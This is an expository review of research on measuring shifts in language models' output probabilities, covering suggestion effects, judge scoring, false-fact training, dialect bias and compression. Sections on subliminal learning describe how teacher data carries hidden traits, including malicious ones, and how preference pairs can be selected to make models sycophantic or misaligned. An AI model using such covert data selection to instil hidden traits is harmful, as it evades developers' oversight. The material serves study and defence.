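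These are counts of changed answers, so they depend on how strongly the student's suggestion influenced each model and on the model's margin, the gap in probability between its top two answers. Larger models may have changed fewer answers because the suggestion shifted their probabilities less, or because they started with larger margins. Log-probabilities could distinguish these explanations, but Arvin collected them only for GPT-4.1-nano.

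Arvin gives one question in detail, whose correct answer is B:

| What the student mentions | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Probability of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No option | 0% | 63.7% | 20.7% | 14.2% |
| A and D | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99.9% |
| C | 0% | 1% | 98.9% | 0% |

When the student mentioned C, the log-odds of C relative to B rose from −1.12 to about 4.6, a paired shift of about 5.7 nats. The student's other remark named both A and D, but only D gained, so the model was not simply repeating whatever the student named.

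The example shows how strong the influence can be, but it doesn't show that greedy decoding misses it, because a greedy test would detect both changes in the answer, from B to D and from B to C.

Arvin provides better evidence in a figure that sorts the options into ten groups by their probability before any suggestion. In every group, options tended to become more probable when the student mentioned them and less probable when the student mentioned others. So probabilities shifted even for options that were far from being the most probable. The figure doesn't show how many options shifted without changing the answer, so we can't tell from it how much a greedy test would have missed.

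Suggestions changed the probabilities little for options that started out very improbable or very probable. Arvin takes this to mean that the model largely resists suggestions there, which is true of its answers. But the figure plots raw probabilities, which would move little at the extremes even if the influence were equally strong everywhere. Adding 2 nats to an option's log-odds raises its probability from 50% to 88%, but from 0.1% to only 0.7%. Plotting log-odds would show whether the model's preference is more stable at the extremes.

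It is also unclear how much of the effect is deference. Naming an option puts it in the prompt, and language models tend to repeat recent text. None of Arvin's conditions has the student name an option to reject it, which would help distinguish deference from repetition.

### A history of earlier verdicts

Things other than opinions can also influence a model's judgments. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) studied whether a run of earlier verdicts affects the next one when a model judges many items in one conversation, which is cheaper than starting a new conversation for each item.

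Temkit asked twelve models yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy, with 21 test items of each kind. Each item appeared either on its own or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with verdicts that were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Temkit sampled ten verdicts per item in each condition at a temperature of 1, for 84,088 responses in total.

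The most common verdicts with and without a history differed in 1,280 of 8,387 comparisons (15.3%). Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since ten samples from an evenly split model can produce a majority for either verdict.

A change in verdicts could come from a small shift in probability on items where "Yes" and "No" were almost tied. To check this, Temkit measured the probability that the first token of GPT-4.1-nano's reply was "Yes" on the 21 code items. There were five conditions: no history, and histories of 5 or 50 verdicts that were mostly "no" or mostly "yes". The average probability without a history was 0.13. All four histories raised it, and the increase was spread across the items, not limited to those that were almost tied. The same was true of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model that started at 0.14.

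Five earlier verdicts had nearly the same effect as fifty on GPT-4.1-nano. On Llama, fifty verdicts raised the probability of "Yes" by 0.04 more than five did when the verdicts were mostly "no", and by 0.13 more when they were mostly "yes".

The direction of the shift is harder to interpret. Mostly-"no" histories raised the probability of "Yes" in both models, although Temkit describes the models as drifting towards the prevailing verdict, and towards "no" in particular. The sampled verdicts shifted the same way. Temkit's bias score for a mostly-"no" history is the increase in the share of "no" verdicts, and it averaged −0.113, so "no" became less common. After mostly-"yes" histories, the share of "yes" rose by only 0.053. Taken at face value, these averages are the opposite of what copying would produce. The experiment is good evidence that a history moves the probabilities, but not that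 models imitate their earlier verdicts.

Part of the difficulty is that a long conversation differs from an empty one in more than its verdicts. In a further test on the code items, Temkit replaced 50 evenly split verdicts with 50 factual questions and answers, such as one about the capital of France. The evenly split verdicts had lowered the share of "no" by 30 percentage points in GPT-4.1-nano and 45 in Llama. The factual questions lowered it by 5 and 18 points, so part of Llama's shift came from having any history. Comparing a mostly-"yes" history with a mostly-"no" history of the same length would better isolate the effect of the verdicts.

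Temkit also found that the shift tended to be larger on items where a model's ten verdicts without a history had disagreed with each other. This would happen even if the history changed every item's log-odds equally, because the same change in log-odds moves a probability more near 50% than near 0% or 100%.

### Expected scores on ordered scales

Log-odds suit a choice between two options. When the options are scores in order, such as 1 to 5, the expected score uses all the probabilities at once. It is the average of the scores, weighted by their probabilities:

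expected score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + K × p(K)

Suppose a model grades two essays. It gives the scores 3, 4 and 5 probabilities of 0.05, 0.55 and 0.40 for the first essay, and 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10 for the second. Greedy decoding gives both essays a 4, but their expected scores are 4.35 and 3.75. An influence that moved the model from the first distribution to the second would lower the expected score by 0.60 without changing the greedy grade.

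Researchers often use language models to judge other models' replies, which makes it possible to check whether these hidden differences mean anything. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the judge's most probable score (the mode) with its expected score (the mean). They used pairs of replies in which people had already picked the better one, 2,985 from the benchmark RewardBench and 1,132 from MT-Bench. A method earned one point for picking the reply that people preferred, half a point for a tie and nothing for the other reply.

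The judges were GPT-4o and three smaller models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained for grading. They scored each reply separately from 1 to 9, scored both replies together, or named the better one. In the last two formats, each judge received every pair in both orders.

The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of 120 comparisons. These overlap heavily, since they cover the same four judges in three formats, with and without written reasoning, on five sets of questions. The gains were nevertheless large when judges scored replies separately and without reasoning:

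| Judge | RewardBench, mode | RewardBench, mean | MT-Bench, mode | MT-Bench, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 71.9% | 81.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.7% | 72.1% | 66.2% | 74.0% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 66.0% | 75.2% | 73.5% | 81.6% |

Ties explain most of the difference. On RewardBench, Llama's most probable score was the same for both replies in 35% of pairs, and the mean score was higher for the better reply in 69% of those. Since a tie earns half a point, breaking these ties should add 0.35 × (0.69 − 0.50), or 6.7 percentage points, and the actual gain was 7.1. GPT-4o tied on 17% of pairs, and its mean score was higher for the better reply in 72% of those, which accounts for 3.7 points of its 4.0-point gain.

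The mean was right on many more of the ties than the roughly half expected if the probabilities below the top score were only noise. So a judge whose greedy scores are equal often does have a preference, and that preference tends to agree with people's.

Wang and colleagues also tried a scale from 1 to 99. GPT-4o's most probable scores tied even more often than before, on 20% of pairs, and Llama's still tied on 24%, perhaps because the judges tend to give the same few scores. Rounding the mean to the nearest whole score worked much better on this scale, with ties on only 3% of pairs for GPT-4o and 7% for Llama.

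Taking an average assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as the step from 8 to 9. Wang and colleagues also tested a method that avoids this assumption. If one score is drawn at random for each reply, the method takes the probability that the first reply's score is higher and subtracts the probability that the second's is higher. On RewardBench it was right 87.8% of the time for GPT-4o and 78.9% for Llama, almost the same as the mean, so assuming equal steps did little harm there.

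### Combining both orders

The probabilities also help when a judge favors whichever reply it reads first. Suppose a judge gives reply A a probability of 0.90 when A comes first and 0.40 when it comes second. Greedy decoding picks A in the first order and B in the second, which amounts to a tie, but the average probability of A is 0.65. In log-odds, A scores 2.20 in the first order and −0.41 in the second. If being first raises A's log-odds by as much as being second lowers them, the judge prefers A by 0.90 nats and the first position by 1.30 nats.

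Wang and colleagues tested this by having Llama write its reasoning and then answer "better", "worse" or "equal". Taking the most probable verdict for each order of the two responses and then combining the verdicts gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench. Averaging the two probability distributions first and then taking the most probable verdict gave 73.1%. On MT-Bench, the same change raised accuracy from 57.5% to 78.1%.

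### When a judge reasons first

Written reasoning narrows the distribution of scores. With scores rescaled from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's separate scores on RewardBench was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. Llama's fell from 0.101 to 0.060.

One reason is that the judge gives its score after writing a single explanation. Suppose half of the explanations a judge might write lead it to a score of 6 and half to a score of 8. After any one explanation the judge looks certain, although it was evenly split before it began writing. Recovering the split would require sampling many explanations and averaging the resulting score distributions, which Wang and colleagues did not try.

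This narrowing removes much of the information the mean draws on. When the judges scored replies separately on RewardBench, dropping the reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points for the mean and 1.4 for the mode. Across both scoring formats, the mean did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons.

The small judges did need reasoning when they had to name the better reply. Without it, Prometheus's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4% even with the mean, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The mean shows a judge's preference whether or not that preference is good. On RewardBench's hardest chat questions, Mistral scored 51.0% with the mode and 39.3% with the mean when it reasoned before naming the better reply. The lower score counts against using the mean to judge replies, but it is useful for studying Mistral's preferences because it shows that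 the model often favours the worse reply.

The mean's advantage in accuracy also disappeared when GPT-4o ranked several replies in one list. On MT-Bench, accuracy was about 86.8% for the mode and 85.9% for the mean, and the differences on two other datasets were similarly small. The mean still had a lower squared error, because it gave weaker preferences where the judge's confidence was lower.

### What the expected score leaves out

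Two very different distributions can have the same mean. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one judge that splits its probability evenly between scores of 1 and 3 and another that puts all of it on 2. Both have an expected score of 2, but the first is uncertain. A change from one to the other would show in the full distribution but not in the expected score.

Liu and colleagues compared the expected score with the most probable score for small judge models on summaries, dialogue, reasoning, helpfulness and translation, using five scales from 1–3 to 1–100. The expected score usually tracked human ratings better. Each scale came first for at least one combination of judge and dataset.

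They then trained a program to combine the scores of six judges, and measured how closely its rankings matched people's on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order:

| What the program received from each judge | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|
| Most probable score | 0.263 |
| Expected score | 0.310 |
| Both scores | 0.367 |
| Both scores and summaries of the judge's uncertainty | 0.378 |

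The most probable score evidently carries some information that the expected score lacks, since using both was better than using either alone. The last step added only 0.011, which could be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues' main method combines the judges' full distributions before calculating a single expected score, and it learns how much weight to give each judge on each example. Agreement averaged 0.383 over ten combinations of dataset and scale, compared with 0.304 when all judges had equal weight. The best single judge for each combination averaged 0.341, which was not significantly different from the method's 0.383. The difference became statistically significant when they added six more combinations, and the method did better than the best single judge in 12 of the 16.

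The method did worse than the best single judge on both scales of TopicalChat, a set of dialogues, and on translations scored from 1 to 5. On the translations, its agreement was 0.038, against 0.141 for the best judge. One of the six judges had a weakly negative agreement of −0.148. The method multiplies the judges' weighted probabilities together, so a judge that gives the right score almost no probability can outweigh several that give it a high probability. Keeping only the two most useful judges and retraining raised agreement to 0.165.

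The scale and how the score is extracted both affect the result, so Liu and colleagues recommend that researchers report both and say whether an expected score comes from token probabilities or from written answers.

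## What training changes in the probabilities and what it leaves

Training can shift a model's probabilities without changing its answers. It can also change the model's answers to one kind of question while leaving closely related associations almost unchanged, and those associations reappear when someone asks in a different way.

### False statements in further training

Developers often continue training a finished model on newer text, some of which is false. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested what happens when that text repeats particular errors. They paired 52 facts with plausible mistakes, such as "tiger" instead of "cheetah" for the fastest animal, and wrote each statement in many styles, from encyclopedia entries to forum posts. They then trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on mixtures in which 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the statements were false.

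The paper defines a model's belief as the log-odds of the true answer against the false one, so a negative value means the model favors the false answer. It also records whether each written answer was true, false or neither. The log-odds below are averages for the 3-billion-parameter model at the end of training, based on the first token of each answer. The share of false answers covers all four model sizes.

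| False statements in the training text | Average log-odds of the true answer | Written answers that were false |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +3 to +4 | 5–9% |
| 50% | −1.5 | 27–33% |
| 90% | −4.5 | 55–64% |
| 100% | −7.3 | 55–64% |

The log-odds and the share of false written answers change at different rates. Raising the share of false statements from 90% to 100% lowered the log-odds by another 2.8 nats, which multiplies the odds in favor of the error by 16, but the share of false answers stayed in the same range. Most of the answers that could flip had already flipped. With 50% false statements, the average log-odds favored the error by more than four to one, yet at most a third of the written answers were false. A few questions that move very far can make an average negative, and the questions did vary widely. Roughly 25% to 35% of written answers also matched neither option.

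Churina and colleagues report that beliefs plateaued for long periods and then flipped suddenly. But they based this on the share of questions with negative log-odds, which can jump even when the log-odds fall smoothly, if many questions cross zero at about the same time. In the 50% mixture, the average log-odds in the final layer were about −0.6 halfway through training and −1.5 at the end, which looks more gradual.

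Training can reverse a model's final answer while the old preference remains in its intermediate layers, as happened with the question about the fastest animal. Researchers can convert the activity at each of a model's layers into logits to see which answer that layer favors. Early in training, the final layer favored "cheetah" by about 4.5 nats. By the end, it favored "tiger" by about 11.5 nats, or roughly 100,000 to one. But the retrained model still favored "cheetah" by 2 or 3 nats as late as layer 24 of 36, and the preference reversed around layer 28. The middle layers showed different patterns on other questions, so this example doesn't show that training usually leaves the old fact in place.

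The log-odds are also a poor measure of the state of the rest of the model. After a few hundred training steps, models could generate fluent justifications for their new errors. One output stated that helium has atomic number 4 "because it has 4 protons in its nucleus". After more than a thousand steps, the errors remained, but the explanations often degenerated into repetition.

### Counting only the most likely reply

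A study that records only which option had the highest log-probability can miss most of the information in the log-probabilities. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten open models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. All the reactions in a training set came from one belief about oneself: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these.

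The test presented new situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. Wu and colleagues calculated each reply's average log-probability per token and counted the reply with the highest average as the model's choice, so the models did not write anything. On 60 questions of kinds that the training had not covered, the share of choices matching the trained belief rose from 16.7% to between 31% and 41%.

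On the remaining 59% to 69% of questions, another reply still scored highest. The count doesn't show whether the trained belief's reply rose from last place to a close second or didn't move. It can also mislead about which belief gained most. Training on "unlovable" reactions increased choices of "unlovable" replies by 9.5 points and of "worthless" replies by 13.7. The "unlovable" replies may have become much more probable but still scored below "worthless" ones that started higher.

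Averaging log-probability over tokens keeps long replies from scoring lower just because they are long, but the reply with the highest average isn't always the most probable. If a five-token reply has a log-probability of −10 and a ten-token reply has −15, the longer one has the higher average (−1.5 per token versus −2.0), even though the model is about 150 times less likely to write it.

Wu and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, training on emotionally neutral reactions raised choices of "worthy" by 14 to 24 points, so some of the apparent effect of "worthy" training came simply from training on conversations of this kind. In the second, they subtracted the score that each reply received after a neutral prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the shift from 22 points to 6, and the remainder was no longer specific to the trained belief. Most of that shift therefore came from higher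 scores for certain sentences regardless of the situation, not from a change in how the model judged each situation.

The training did affect behavior elsewhere. Models trained on "incapable" reactions answered factual questions about as accurately as those trained on "capable" ones when they had to pick an answer. When "I don't know" was also an option, the "incapable" models chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both versions could answer correctly. Training had made "I don't know" more probable while leaving the models' knowledge largely intact, and a test that only counted correct answers would have made this look like a loss of knowledge.

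### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Small shifts in probability can also pass from one model to another. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from training data that never mentions it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, describe the usual experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025:

1. A researcher gives a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
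2. The teacher responds to unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers.
3. The researcher trains a "student" model on those responses, without the instruction.
4. The researcher asks the student about the trait, for example by asking for its favorite animal.

The student often names cats more than it did before, although it has seen only numbers.

This is possible because the instruction slightly changes the probabilities of the numbers. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measure the change with a preference gap:

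preference gap = log-probability of a response with the trait instruction − its average log-probability with neutral instructions

Suppose a teacher normally continues a list with 7 with probability 0.60 and 3 with probability 0.40, and an instruction to love owls changes these to 0.65 and 0.35. The greedy answer is 7 either way. The instruction raises the log-probability of 7 by 0.080 nats and lowers that of 3 by 0.134 nats. Since the owl-loving teacher writes 7 65% of the time, the average change over its data is 0.65 × 0.080 − 0.35 × 0.134, or about 0.005 nats. One number provides almost no evidence of the instruction, but ten thousand independent choices like this would favor the owl instruction over the neutral one by about 53 nats.

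Liu and colleagues prove that the average gap in a teacher's own sampled responses equals the average KL divergence between the teacher's distribution with the trait instruction and its distributions with the neutral ones. The average gap is therefore positive if the instruction changes the responses' probabilities at all. Training on these responses makes them more probable without the instruction, which tends to push a student that started as a copy of the teacher towards the state the instruction would have produced.

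Other experiments support parts of this account. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), artificial sequences that kept only the frequencies of the teacher's numbers preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in very small models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a teacher's paraphrases of ordinary text, rather than numbers, also passed a preference for tigers to a student, and that a single vector in the model's internal activity accounted for the effect.

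The teacher's instruction can also be recovered from the data. Hu and colleagues searched for the instruction that made a set of number sequences most probable, and 18 of their 20 searches returned one that named the right animal. Their method also worked on some data that had not changed the student, so data can carry a trait that ordinary training does not pick up.

### A few tokens carry most of the gap

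A few tokens account for most of the gap in each response. Liu and colleagues gave a model about 7,300 owl-related number sequences and 7,400 from a teacher with a malicious instruction. The model read the same fixed text under each instruction (teacher forcing), and they calculated the gap at every token. On average, the five tokens with the largest absolute gaps accounted for 67% of the total absolute gap in the owl sequences and 71% in the others.

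Some concentration would occur by chance, because the five largest values in any set make up a disproportionate share of the total. If the gaps in a response of about 40 tokens, the typical length in these experiments, followed a bell curve around zero, the top five would account for about 31% of the total. The observed concentration is much stronger. However, it only describes where the probabilities move most, and the tokens it counts include some that point away from the trait.

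Liu and colleagues connect this to earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues, who looked for positions where teachers with different traits choose different tokens. Training on those positions alone preserved the transfer, and leaving them out weakened it. If these positions also have the largest gaps, averaging over all positions would dilute the signal, since most barely change.

### When small shifts add up

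To test whether the gaps have consequences, Liu and colleagues sorted number sequences by preference gap, divided them into six groups of 10,000 and trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B on each. The sequences in the owl test came from a teacher instructed to love cats, so only the sorting determined how strongly each group favored owls.

| Group, by preference gap | Answers naming owls | Malicious answers |
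|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | 15.7% | 36.4% |
| 2 | 16.3% | 41.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 32.7% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 13.0% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 15.6% |
| 6 (lowest) | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The model named owls in 1.1% of answers before training, so selecting data by small differences in probability had a large effect. But each figure comes from a single training run, and results varied a lot between runs in the main experiments. In Llama-3.1-8B, only the top owl group stood out, at 8.7%, and the malicious groups showed no clear pattern.

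The gap of a single response predicted little about its effect on the student. Its correlation with the change after one training step was between 0.05 and 0.27. When Liu and colleagues compared the average gaps of ten groups with the change after 200 steps, the correlations were 0.77 to 0.85. Part of that increase is expected because averaging removes much of the noise in individual responses. Still, shifts that are negligible individually can clearly accumulate when many are in the same direction.

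Training can also shift a student's probabilities without visibly changing its answers. Liu and colleagues measured the changes in log-probability for a fixed set of questions and answers and combined them into one score that starts at zero. Training Llama on data from a teacher model that favored whales raised the score by 4.3, but whales appeared in only 0.6% of its free answers, up from 0.5%. For dogs, the score rose by 2.6 while mentions stayed at about 0.1%. These percentages come from 10,000 sampled answers per model, so even extensive sampling would have missed the shift.

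Penalizing the student during training whenever the same score moved too far from zero reduced owl answers in Qwen from 31% to 2%, and malicious answers from 30% to 6%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task. This is better evidence than a correlation that the shift contributes to the behavior. Some malicious answers remained even though the score had barely moved, so it does not completely measure the trait.

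A teacher's preference score can be incomplete in the same way. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* compares teachers whose training documents stated a preference at the beginning with teachers whose documents stated it at the end. Both kinds were about equally biased, but those trained with the statement at the beginning passed on much less of their preference. The teachers' next-token probabilities evidently differed in ways that the score didn't measure.

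Training can also change a model's wording when its choice stays the same. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines models that pick an image and write a response. In 334 cases, the biased teacher, its student and a control student all picked the same image. With animal names and choice labels removed, the biased student's wording was closer to the teacher's in 168 of these cases, the control's was closer in 71, and the two tied in 95.

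These effects depend on the student's relationship to the teacher. After training on number sequences from a Qwen teacher, a Qwen student named owls in 10.4% of its answers. With sequences from Llama or Gemma teachers, it did so in only 1% to 2%, close to its rate before training, even though Liu and colleagues had picked the sequences with the largest gaps for that student.

Selecting existing data can get around this limit. Developers often train models on preference pairs, each containing a preferred reply and a rejected one. Logit-Linear Selection, which Aden-Ali and colleagues introduced in 2026, measures how far a hidden instruction shifts the log-odds of the preferred reply against the rejected one, and keeps the pairs with large shifts in the desired direction. This is the paired shift with the instruction as the influence. Hu and colleagues used the method to pick subsets of a public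 dataset that made models sycophantic or misaligned, and the effects carried over to different student models. So a shift too small to change which reply a model prefers can still matter if someone uses it to choose thousands of training examples.

### The same message in two dialects

Training can also change what a model answers to a direct question without changing the associations behind it. The best-known evidence comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, who studied models that are now several generations old. They adapted a method from the study of language attitudes, in which people hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers. Their version, matched guise probing, works as follows:

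1. Take a tweet in African American English and a version with the same meaning in Standard American English. Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 such pairs.
2. Put each version into a prompt such as: A person who says "…" tends to be
3. Record the probability that the model gives to a trait word, such as "lazy", as the next word.
4. Subtract the word's log-probability after the standard version from its log-probability after the African American English version.
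5. Average the differences over all the tweets, and then over several wordings of the prompt.

A positive result means that the model associates the word more with African American English. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.004 after one version and 0.003 after the other, the log probabilities differ by 0.29 nats. Greedy decoding would never show this difference, because "lazy" is far from the most probable word in either case.

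Like the paired shift, the method cancels out the model's general liking for a word. But because it follows one word at a time, it doesn't cancel out a change that affects all the words on the list. If a dialect makes a model more likely to continue with something other than an adjective, every adjective's score falls. Comparing adjectives with one another avoids this problem, so Hofmann and colleagues ranked them. They also calculated stereotype strength, which is the average score of adjectives that Americans chose for African Americans in a 1933 study, minus the average score of the other adjectives. (They ran a second version with unrelated tweets in each dialect, which is more realistic but lets the subject matter influence the result, and combined the two.)

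The five adjectives that GPT-4 associated most with African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompts named race instead of using dialect, the top five for Black people were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Hofmann and colleagues call the first set covert stereotypes and the second overt stereotypes. Both sets come from the model's probabilities, so the contrast is between two kinds of prompt, not between the model's written answers and its probabilities.

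### What training on human feedback changed

Training on human feedback uses people's ratings of a model's replies to make the model more helpful and less offensive. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with its successor GPT-3.5. Favorability is the average rating of the top five adjectives on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Favorability, race named | −0.22 | 1.05 |
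| Favorability, dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |
| Stereotype strength, race named | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Stereotype strength, dialect only | 0.153 | 0.187 |

The two changes with race named were statistically significant, but the two with dialect alone were not. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that feedback training teaches models to conceal racism. A simpler explanation is that raters penalize the open prejudice they see but rarely encounter anything that would lead them to correct how a model responds to a dialect. The comparison does not establish how much human feedback contributed, because the two commercial models may differ in other ways.

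In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) therefore trained Llama 3 8B themselves, using three methods of preference training and a public dataset of helpful and harmless replies. They conclude that none of the methods meaningfully changed the covert associations, while the overt ones were easier to change.

Their figures for one of the methods, direct preference optimization, partly support this. With matched tweets, the trait scores rose by 0.175 on average, about as much as the whole stereotype strength in the table above. But the standard deviation of the changes was only 0.031, so nearly all the traits rose together and their order hardly changed. With race named, the scores fell by 0.365 on average and the changes varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.232. However, covert associations were much less stable with unmatched tweets than with matched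 ones, since the standard deviation of the changes there was 0.201.

Llama 3 also started with a different pattern, associating both very unfavorable and very favorable traits with African American English and neutral ones with Standard American English. All the models that Barnhart and colleagues tested had unfavorable overt associations with African Americans, unlike GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Prejudice that appears only through dialect is therefore not a general feature of language models, although training can produce it.

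In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three newer models rate tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated African American English less favorably, and the difference grew when they saw both dialect versions of a tweet together. Naming the dialects increased it further. Kondapally and colleagues present this last result as contrary to the earlier findings, but they named the dialect of a tweet, whereas Hofmann and colleagues named the race of a person. Feedback training may have changed models' responses to one kind of label more than to the other.

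They also compared the log-likelihood of each rating between the two dialects, which can reveal a difference even when the final ratings are identical. They then trained models to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. This reduced the gap on some traits when the models rated tweets separately, but not consistently when the models rated tweets side by side. A developer who tested only separate ratings could wrongly conclude that the training had solved the problem.

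### From associations to decisions

Language models learn to predict text, and people have written many prejudiced things about speakers of African American English. A model that gives "lazy" a higher probability after a tweet in African American English might only be predicting what other people would write, so the association may not be evidence of an attitude.

Hofmann and colleagues found that neither a general aversion to dialects nor an aversion to nonstandard spelling and grammar could adequately explain the results. They also found that the associations grew stronger as a text contained more features of African American English. This shows that the associations are specific to that dialect, but they could still be predictions of other people's prejudice.

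A better reply is to test whether the associations affect decisions. The employment test by Hofmann and colleagues does little to answer the objection, because it replaces the adjectives with occupations and so measures the same kind of association. The occupations most associated with African American English included cook, soldier and guard, while those least associated with it included psychologist, professor and economist. Across 65 occupations, a stronger association predicted lower prestige, but it explained only 19% of the variation, and the relationship was not statistically significant for GPT-3.5 alone.

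In the criminal-justice tests, the models' only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. When they had to choose a verdict for an unspecified crime, they chose conviction for 68.7% of the tweets in African American English and 62.1% of those in Standard American English. When the task was to choose a sentence for first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% and 22.8% of the tweets, respectively.

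These percentages show how often each verdict had the higher value after Hofmann and colleagues adjusted for its probability without a tweet, not how often the models would have written it. Suppose "life" has a probability of 0.60 without a tweet and 0.50 with one, while "death" goes from 0.20 to 0.25. "Death" has risen by a quarter and "life" has fallen by a sixth, so the case counts as a death sentence, although greedy decoding would still choose "life". The gap between dialects is more informative than either percentage because both dialects received the same adjustment.

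The tests show that dialect can change a model's choice about a person when the model has no relevant evidence. They don't show how much dialect would matter in a real case file, where other evidence might widen the margin between the options. The ratings that Kondapally and colleagues collected are more direct evidence, because the newer models wrote those scores themselves. Neither result establishes that a model holds an attitude in the human sense, but someone whose application a model ranks would be affected whether or not it does.

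## Measuring the distance between two models' output distributions

Log-odds and expected scores work only when a tester knows which options to compare. To check whether an update changed a model at all, a tester can instead compare the old and new probabilities of every token in the vocabulary. This can reveal shifts nobody thought to look for, but it reduces them to a single number that doesn't show which tokens became more or less likely.

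Total variation, the share of probability that has moved, is one such number. Another is the KL divergence, which averages the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's:

KL = p₁ log (p₁ / q₁) + p₂ log (p₂ / q₂) + … + pₙ log (pₙ / qₙ)

Suppose a customer-service model has three possible replies to a refund request, and an update changes their probabilities:

| Reply | Before (p) | After (q) | Absolute difference | p log (p / q) |
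|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.109 |
| Ask | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.069 |

Total variation is half the sum of the fourth column, or 0.10. The KL divergence is the sum of the last column, or 0.040 nats. Both show a change, although the greedy answer is still "approve".

Swapping the two models leaves total variation at 0.10 but raises the KL divergence to 0.047 nats. KL divergence has no upper limit. If the update had moved all of the 0.10 probability on "refuse" to "approve", total variation would still be 0.10, but the KL divergence would be infinite because "refuse" would have a probability of zero. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, prefer total variation partly for these reasons.

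### Comparing models on the same text

Two models that write freely soon produce different texts, and from then on their probabilities answer different questions. Teacher forcing avoids this by making both models read the same text:

1. The original model writes a text greedily, or the tester picks an existing one.
2. Both models read it from the beginning. At each position, the tester records their probabilities for the next token.
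3. Whatever either model would have picked, both then read the token that actually comes next in the text.
4. The tester calculates the distance at each position and averages over all positions.

The same records give the flip rate, which is the share of positions where the two models have different most probable tokens.

*Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for a model with a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, storing one full distribution takes about 485 kilobytes, while storing only the 60 most probable tokens takes 480 bytes. Keeping only the most probable tokens usually changes the measured distance little. Felicio kept 64 and pooled the rest, which typically lowered total variation by about 0.1%.

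### The same accuracy with different answers

Most research on these distances is about compressed models, because their developers want them to behave like the originals. One compression method, quantization, stores a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16. Another, pruning, removes some of the weights or sets them to zero.

Developers used to judge compression mainly by whether accuracy held up. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, showed how much this can miss. They compared original and quantized models question by question and counted how many answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. These are some of their results on MMLU:

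| Model | Quantization | Change in accuracy (points) | Answers that changed between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B | 8-bit, LLM.int8() | 0.00 | 3.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 4-bit, GPTQ | −0.14 | 6.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4-bit, bitsandbytes | −0.78 | 5.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 8-bit, SmoothQuant | −2.36 | 13.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8-bit, GPTQ | −0.01 | 0.3% |

In the second row, about 3.3% of the answers went from right to wrong and 3.2% from wrong to right. Pruning had a similar effect. As Dutta and colleagues removed more layers from Llama 2 13B, its accuracy changed little at first, but the number of changed answers rose steadily.

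They call these changes "flips" but don't count an answer that changes from one wrong option to another. Counting those would raise the MMLU figures by about 43%.

The gains and losses nearly cancel, even though only one of the three options a wrong answer can change to is right. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to wrong answers being easier to change, because the top option leads by a smaller margin. In Llama 2 70B, the average lead was 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones. The 4-bit version in the table changed 13.2% of the wrong answers and 5.0% of the right ones. The paper's figures also imply that about half of the changed wrong answers became right, more than the third expected if the model had picked among the other options at random.

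Across models and methods, the KL divergence had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the share of MMLU answers that changed, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the results in the same order.

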